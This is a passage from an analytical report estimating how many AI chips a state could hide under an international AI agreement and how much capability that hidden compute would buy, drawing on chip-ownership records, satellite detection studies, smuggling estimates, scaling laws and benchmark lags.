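The one-year column of the table contains 3.65 times as much compute as the 100-day column, but a state would gain less than that by training for a year, because better chips and methods arrive during a long run and a developer who started later could use them from the beginning. In a simple model of this trade-off by Sevilla and colleagues, a developer must finish by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run lasting L years then has an effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), because each extra year of training means starting with technology a year older. Effective compute is largest when L = 1/g.

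With the growth rates used in the 2022 calculation, the best length for a training run was about 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the calculation with estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, which cut the best length to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of actual frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach this limit around 2027.

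A state with a fixed hidden stock of chips has less reason to keep its training run short, because starting later would give it better methods but not better chips. If methods improve threefold each year, the best length is about 11 months. A 100-day run with the same deadline would perform only 30% as many operations, but it would achieve about 60% of the effective compute because it would start later and use better methods. Runs much longer than 11 months also achieve less. A state with three years available would get about three times as much effective compute by waiting about two years and training for the last 11 months as by training from the start.

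If the agreement slows research, a cheater has more to gain from a longer training run. Under a halt that held improvements in methods to 1.3-fold a year, the best run would last almost four years, and about 2,100 H100-equivalents could supply 10^26 FLOP in that time. The model treats methods as fixed once a run begins, but a developer can change some of them midway, which makes long runs more attractive than the model implies. Inspectors under a halt that slowed research would therefore have to look for smaller stocks of chips over a longer period.

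The number of chips needed to perform 10^26 FLOP within a year depends heavily on the assumptions. A competent team using 8-bit arithmetic for the full year at 40% utilisation would need about 4,000. A team that had to finish in 100 days at Beam's 18% utilisation, with a threefold penalty for scattered sites, would need about 190,000. If the parties want a limit that is safe against a capable opponent, they have to base it on the lower figure.

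### Compute outside the final run

The formula gives an upper limit for one run, and a working programme needs more compute than that. For example, Reflection's pre-training of Beam took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule, which fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents could supply in 100 days at 40% utilisation. But Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which equal about 26,000 H100s if each has the 16-bit speed of the closely related GB200. At the utilisation that Reflection measured, the reinforcement learning took about four times as much chip time as the pre-training, so a state that matched only the pre-training figure would have an unfinished model.

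Experiments also need chips, and Dean expected training runs to take only about a fifth of a leading company's compute by 2027. If a covert programme divided its compute the same way, it would need about 145,000 H100-equivalents to devote 29,000 to a run of 10^26 FLOP.

A completed run may also produce a poor model. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience were both trained over the internet. Psyche Consilience used nearly five times as much compute but did worse on all three tests in the table. Its MMLU score of 24.2% is about what a model would get by guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

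## Chip records and detection studies on how much could stay hidden

A state needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and perhaps 145,000 for a programme that also runs experiments. To judge whether it could hide that many chips, researchers have compared chip production with ownership records, tested how small a data centre can be and still show up in satellite images, and modelled a determined effort to cheat. US export controls also provide a real case, because buyers in China have obtained large numbers of restricted chips.

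### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Because so few companies are involved, production is fairly well known, and anyone who can trace most chips to their owners can estimate how many are missing.

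Koopmanschap and Barten use public data from Epoch AI to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million, about 5% of the world's stock, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

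The limit of one million chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten do not show how they get to it from 4.5 million, and they also write that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. But the one million covers the whole world, and a single cheating state would probably hold only part of it.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had confirmed the sites of only 15% of the chips (about 3 million) using permits, company documents and satellite images, although it looked only for large facilities. A government planning to cheat could take over chips whose ownership nobody had doubted, so inspectors would have to see the chips and compare them with the records.

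Such a comparison exposed the gap at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly recent models, with computing power equal to about 111,000 H100s. A stocktake can reveal a loss of this size, but not where the chips went.

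Records can also be wrong from the start. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. A die is the silicon at the centre of a chip, and it needs memory and packaging before it can be used. Chinese manufacturers have probably lacked the memory to finish all of these dies quickly, but an analyst relying on TSMC's customer names would still have assigned them to the wrong owners.

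If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think that such tracking is technically feasible and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips because it would be too large and complex. A state's hidden stock would then never grow, and it would gradually shrink as chips broke down.

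### How small a data centre can escape notice

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, data centres that nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and has an unusually large cooling plant for its building. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like that of many ordinary commercial buildings, and a 100-chip site has no distinctive features visible from outside.

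The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centres among buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. If the limit is near 3.2 megawatts, the smallest site it could detect would hold about 3,200 H100s.

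Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study, and that it demonstrates detection at 10 megawatts but does not establish that smaller sites are undetectable. They add that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. The amount of computing power that fits under the megawatt limit will also grow over time, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

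After finding a large building full of computers, inspectors would still have to check whether it is being used to break the agreement, since most such buildings are not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably omits some company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of these, but the same study puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. Cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone.

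A state that breaks an agreement would try to hide its site, and there is much less evidence about actively hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They give no probability and say active concealment is under-investigated. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and one with 100,000 would need about 29 days.

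These sizes apply to individual sites, and a state could have several. Ten sites of 9,000 chips would hold 90,000 in total, though training across them might waste up to two-thirds of their compute. Each additional site also raises the chance of being caught. If each site independently had an 80% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all ten would escape is 11%.

### Smuggling despite export controls

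The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first collected indictments and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and $2.5 billion of servers that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted. Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had become public, and allowed for false allegations and chips that never reached China. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents,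 with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method starts from the market inside China, where reporters had counted sellers of restricted chips and asked some of them about their trade. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for purchases that bypassed the market. The median estimate was 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Volume per seller was especially uncertain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year for most of the period.

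The two medians are close, but the methods share some evidence, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI averaged their simulated results, which produced a narrower interval than either method alone. The narrower interval is justified only if the methods' errors are largely independent, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than published. The assumed detection rate also has little direct support. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). With a rate of 10%, the first method would give 2.5 times as many chips.

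Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's 159,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Much of the difference in totals comes from Epoch AI's assumption that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

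Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is compatible with a total of several hundred thousand from all countries.

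Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) found numerical patterns in the weights of six recent Chinese models that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The match suggests that the developers trained on Blackwell, but it does not show how many chips they used or where. Chinese companies can generally rent such chips abroad without breaking US rules.

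The smuggling total shows how many chips can cross a border despite a hostile government's efforts to stop them, but it probably overstates how many could stay hidden once inspections under an AI agreement began. Export controls had no register of chips and no inspectors inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. The 660,000 chips are also scattered among many buyers, and a government would have to gather them for a secret programme without anyone revealing it.

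Some of the smuggled chips are probably also among the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. They list 1.12 million chips for China, close to the number Epoch AI thinks China acquired legally or made itself, so they seem to count the smuggled chips under other owners. Adding the smuggled chips to the unaccounted million would count many chips twice.

### A model of a competent effort to cheat

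*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, describes an agreement between the United States and China in 2029 and has a supplement on covert projects. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun one year before the agreement could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) when the agreement took effect.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the search for existing chips in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in giant data centres whose size and power use make them hard to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. New chips would go only to licensed customers under both countries' supervision. The hidden share thus depends mainly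 on how many chips are outside the giant sites and have misleading records.

The estimate also depends on what counts as being caught. The interval covers chips China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might still strongly suspect a violation, and if it were willing to act on that suspicion, it could limit China to a smaller stock.

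The group's median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the 200 million it expects the world to have at the start of 2029. In the story itself, the secret project has only about 500,000. If the same shares applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's ownership data, the interval would run from about 20,000 to 280,000, with a median near 150,000. That many chips could perform 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as Grok 4's training took. They would also be just enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP and the experiments behind it. However, nobody has tested whether the shares would hold for a smaller world stock, and a smuggling network that can move 150,000 chips might not be able to move ten times as many by 2029.

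In Alexander's summary, the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is twice the group's median share and just above the top of its interval, 1.4% of the world's compute. He also makes a much stronger claim, that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so 1.5% of its chips would be only 0.15% of the world's. The top of the group's interval would be about 14% of China's compute.

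Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the top of the interval. Both estimates could be right if a search at the start of an agreement found at least half of the smuggled stock. This is plausible because public allegations already cover an amount equal to 43% of Epoch AI's median, but they don't include the current location of most of those chips.

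The median of 1.5 million does not account for discovery after the agreement begins. The AI Futures Project separately estimates that, in its scenario, a secret project has a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. That estimate combines detection with research speed, so it cannot be used to work out how many hidden chips inspectors would eventually find.

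The model also relies heavily on judgement. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) calls it the group's current best guess. Many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and Larsen thinks further work could improve the analysis significantly. The model's main advantage over the other estimates is that it considers an effort to hide chips from a deliberate search.

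### Undeclared work on declared chips

Declared chips could also do forbidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work inspectors could not rule out if they measured only a machine's electricity use. They express this as a fraction, dividing the largest number of hidden operations consistent with the readings by the number the machine could perform at peak speed in the same time.

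For Nvidia's A100 chips, hidden work as a fraction of capacity was 1.16 in the worst case. The fraction can exceed 1 because peak speed refers to the declared number format, which may not be the chip's fastest. The worst case is a cautious upper limit because it sets every unknown quantity to the value most favourable to a cheater, and a real machine might not be able to combine all those values. But hidden work still came to at least 0.41 of capacity in an adversarial test, so power readings alone provide weak assurance.

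Additional checks reduced the limit to 0.059 in the most restricted case that Kimpson and colleagues considered. They assume a perfect power meter and that the declared work took place, which inspectors would have to verify by other means. They measured only one older type of chip, so the fraction could differ for current hardware.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, arrive at a similar number for a different kind of check. They propose that AI companies log all their computing work and regularly publish how they divide it between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. They argue that the basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat under a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, pacing reduces research on new capabilities from 66% of a company's compute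 to 20%. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 20% could be using 26%, almost a third more than it reports.

With an error of 6%, the United States, which has 72% of the world's compute, could have the equivalent of about 870,000 of the 20.2 million chips doing undeclared work, while China, which has 10%, could have about 120,000. Because the same percentage error would allow the United States seven times as much undeclared work, Chinese negotiators might reasonably insist on a limit on the number of chips rather than a percentage.

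An agreement could eliminate this source of covert compute by requiring the chips to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. In a non-specialist's overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) reports that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to deploy. An immediate halt to training would therefore probably mean closing data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm the closures. If an agreement kept data centres open, undeclared work could provide more covert compute than hidden chips.

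### Quantities by route

For a single state hiding chips today, the most relevant range is 20,000 to 280,000 chips, derived from the AI Futures Project's shares. With 20,000 chips, a state would need about five months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it could not finish one in 100 days. The upper figure of 280,000 is nearly twice what a programme with its own experiments would need. The quantities in the table cannot be added together because the routes overlap.

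| Route | Plausible quantity | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with no traceable owner, all countries | About 1 million; up to 4.5 million if investigators could trace no more | Koopmanschap and Barten | Low: rough upper limit |
| One undeclared site, not deliberately hidden | Up to about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Koopmanschap and Barten | Low to moderate: one classifier study |
| One deliberately hidden site | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents not ruled out | Koopmanschap and Barten | Low: little research on concealment |
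| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI | Moderate for the total; low for how much could stay hidden |
| Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement | 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute; 20,000 to 280,000 of today's chips | AI Futures Project | Low: expert judgement |
| Declared chips checked only by power readings | At least 41% of declared capacity | Kimpson and colleagues | Moderate for A100s; low for newer chips |
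| Declared chips with the strictest added checks | Up to 5.9% of declared capacity | Kimpson and colleagues | Low to moderate: assumes perfect meters and genuine declared work |
| Declared chips under robust auditing | About 6% error | Dean and Larsen | Low: proposed system, not yet in use |

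## Statistical evidence on what a compute gap costs in capability

A state might hide 20,000 to 280,000 chips today. OpenAI, a leading company, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 6 to 85 times as many. Researchers have two main ways to estimate how much worse this gap would make the state's model. They can fit formulas to training runs of different sizes, or compare real developers with different amounts of compute.

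### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next fragment, so a lower loss means better predictions.

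Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in training. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text. By the six-operations rule, the training compute is C = 6ND. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, and the formula gives the combination of model size and text with the lowest loss.

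Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should double the amount of training text whenever they double the size of the model. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, with the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla used four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. The formula is now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law.

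The original fitted values were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded β to 0.28 in the published text, which made the predictions worse. The published values implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected values imply about 20, which is the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

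With the corrected values, the best model for 10^26 FLOP has about 1.0 trillion weights and trains on 16 trillion fragments. The size term is then 0.032 and the text term 0.031, which gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.032 + 0.031 = 1.880. The same calculation for budgets ten times smaller and larger gives:

| Training FLOP | Weights | Text fragments | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
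| 10^25 | 0.31 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.042 |

A hundredfold increase in compute, from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, lowers the loss by less than 3%. The model's typical probability for the correct fragment (the geometric mean) rises only from 14.8% to 15.6%. The change looks small mainly because compute cannot reduce E, which makes up at least 95% of the loss at these scales. The rest of the loss falls by more than half.

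These predictions are also uncertain. Hoffmann's original values give a loss of 1.795 at 10^26 FLOP, so the two fits differ by more than the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute. Even training the largest of the 400 models on the longest text would have taken only about 5×10^22 FLOP, so predicting loss at 10^26 FLOP means extrapolating at least 2,000-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicted losses poorly when the largest test run used 50 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. The errors grew as that ratio increased.

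Even an exact prediction of loss would be a poor guide to strategic value. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an ability that affects few passages, such as finding a security flaw in a program, barely changes it. Post-training can also greatly improve a model's abilities without lowering its loss on ordinary text. Despite its size, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and which was trained to reason at length before answering.

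### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges its tests by a method from educational testing called item response theory. A student's chance of answering an exam question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI treats models as students and whole benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as questions. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point:

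expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Models therefore don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, and models with scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one can link the two. The unit is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

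*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no information about dates or compute. Epoch AI now finds that the frontier rose along two straight lines, by 6 points a year with conventional models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The frontier score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

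Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November 2026 was about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 extends about 3 points either way, or nearly three months of progress at the current rate, so differences of a month or two between models are often too small to measure.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor G each year. A developer with the same methods but r times less compute can train a model equal to the frontier model of t years ago, where G^t = r. The lag is therefore:

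t = log r / log G

OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If training runs grew at the same rate, and better methods contributed a further threefold gain each year, as Epoch AI estimates, G would be 4 × 3 = 12. The table uses this value, with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents as the comparison. The fourth column lists the frontier model at the corresponding date, counting back from early November 2026.

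| Compute gap | Chips, against 1.7 million | Lag if G = 12 | Frontier model at that date (index score) | Time for a fixed stock to match today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 170,000 | 11 months | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | 25 months |
| Hundredfold | 17,000 | 22 months | o1 (143) | 50 months |
| Thousandfold | 1,700 | 33 months | GPT-4 (126) | 75 months |

The times in the last column are longer because they show the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. scaling01 distinguishes this from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The leader's past progress came from both more chips and better methods. A state with a fixed hidden stock of chips can improve only through better methods, so it takes more than twice as long to make the same progress.

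The forward-looking gap matters more under a halt, when the cheater has to pass a fixed frontier. If secrecy and research restrictions limited improvements in methods to 1.3-fold a year, a state with a tenfold gap would need almost nine years to catch up using the same chips and run length.

If G is 12, a state with 280,000 hidden chips would be about 9 months behind a company with OpenAI's compute, and one with 20,000 would be about 21 months behind. To stay that close, either state would need the company's methods and would have to divide its compute the same way. These lags are sensitive to G. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that training runs may have grown much more slowly than total compute. If training runs had stopped growing and methods still improved only threefold a year, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of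 25 months instead of 11.

### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips, and China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Epoch AI finds that US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

Estimates for individual models depend heavily on which tests are used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, assessed two of the models below, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI compared results on its own tests, some of them unpublished, with results on tests the developer had chosen. The Kimi K3 figures come from scaling01.

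| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Measure | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI's tests, all fields | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI's cyber tests | about 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
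| Kimi K3 | July | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

scaling01 prefers the Epoch index because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and takes no account of how hard each test is. Developers can also improve their scores on well-known public tests by training for them, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's unpublished ones.

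The gap seems to have widened in late 2026. In August, Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, with 157 points. US developers had reached that level in February or March. If no Chinese developer had passed that score by early November, when Claude Fable 5.2 appeared, the lag would have been eight to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and mentioned export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

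Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. But a small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay. Kimi K3 scored about 3% below Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index but was roughly five months behind the US frontier. Percentage gaps on such an index also mean little because its zero point is arbitrary.

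The formula predicts a lag of about 9 months for a sevenfold gap if G is 12, and about 22 months if G is 3. The average lag of seven months is much closer to the first prediction. This is weak support for G = 12, because the two countries' developers differ in more than their chips, and national totals do not show how much compute went into any particular training run.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, probably shortens the lag caused by a compute gap. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese laboratories, but outsiders don't know how much it helped them. Published research also spares followers many experiments, and even without it they can see from the leader's products which directions work. However, comparisons of public releases can understate the lag. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of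 Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

Copying helps a follower approach the frontier much more than it helps the follower pass it. A state cheating under a halt would have no stronger model to learn from once it reached the permitted level. The Chinese record therefore probably understates how much a compute gap would slow such a state.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also affect how much advantage hidden chips give. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month lag, from a Mozilla study of Chinese models. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, so the estimated lag depends partly on how analysts convert scores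 into time.

On either figure, a state that trained a model from scratch on 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips and ended up 9 to 21 months behind would do worse than one that downloaded a free model. As long as developers keep publishing such models, small hidden stocks of chips are more useful for improving or running them than for repeating their training. If an agreement ended open publication, states would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

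### Smooth and abrupt gains

An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a competition mathematics test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics test is too easy to separate the two models, so a government that looked only at such tests would conclude that the gap had closed.

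Researchers disagree about whether important abilities appear gradually as models grow or suddenly at some threshold. If gains are gradual, a model slightly behind the frontier is nearly as useful as the best one, but if they are sudden, it may lack the ability that matters most.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, contains evidence for both views. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and they get credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which looks like gradual progress. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for any of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

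Some consider such jumps misleading because of how the tests are scored. When a task requires many steps, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden gain on the whole task. The testers also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each step from 93% to 99% would be enough to raise the share of completed attacks from about one in ten to about seven in ten.

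This explanation makes the jump easier to predict but no less important. An attacker who needs to complete all 32 steps of an attack gains little from completing the first 17, which is how far Kimi K3 got on average. Whether the difference matters in practice depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If there are none, a model that succeeds one time in ten can keep trying, and it has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but against a real target, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the rest.

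Kimi K3's score of zero is also weaker evidence of a threshold than it appears. Even if the model had the same 7% chance of success on every flaw, it would fail all 41 attempts about one time in twenty. The models compared differ in training data and post-training as well as compute, so the comparison cannot establish how many more chips Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, would have needed to close the gap.

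If dangerous abilities improve gradually, the parties can set a limit on hidden chips by deciding how many months of lag they require. If an ability appears abruptly, they also need to know how far above the permitted frontier it appears, and they may not be able to find out without building the forbidden model. Suppose it appears 6 index points above the frontier, the same as the distance between Claude Fable 5.2 and the earlier trend. If the index rises 14 points a year and G is 12, a cheater would need about three times the effective compute of the best permitted model. A year of improvement in methods, at the rate Epoch AI estimates, would supply that without additional chips.

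## Measurements of how fast the compute requirement falls

The threefold annual gain from better methods is one of several estimates. Published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error margins, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The rate determines how soon a hidden stock of chips that is too small today would become large enough.

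### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers express an improvement in methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3×10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^25, the gain is threefold. The gain can come from better training data as well as from a better model design or training procedure, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

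The simplest way to estimate the annual gain in compute efficiency is to choose a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line. Few models qualify, so the results are noisy, and some fits imply implausible rates such as 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI also gets a more believable rate by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

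Other researchers fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and date, as Anson Ho and colleagues did in 2024 with hundreds of language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ho's team found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

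Researchers can avoid that problem by training models with and without an improvement and comparing the compute they need. But training is expensive, so these experiments use small models, and their results may not hold for large ones.

### Estimates of sixfold and more

Ho and other colleagues produced a higher estimate in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines their capability scores with training compute in a simple formula:

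capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute provides, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models within a generation shared methods and data and differed mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying training compute by about six (e^(0.297/0.168)) each year.

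The range around this estimate is 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The first two LLaMA generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues do not know why the third is so different, and they trust it less. They also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in large and small training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

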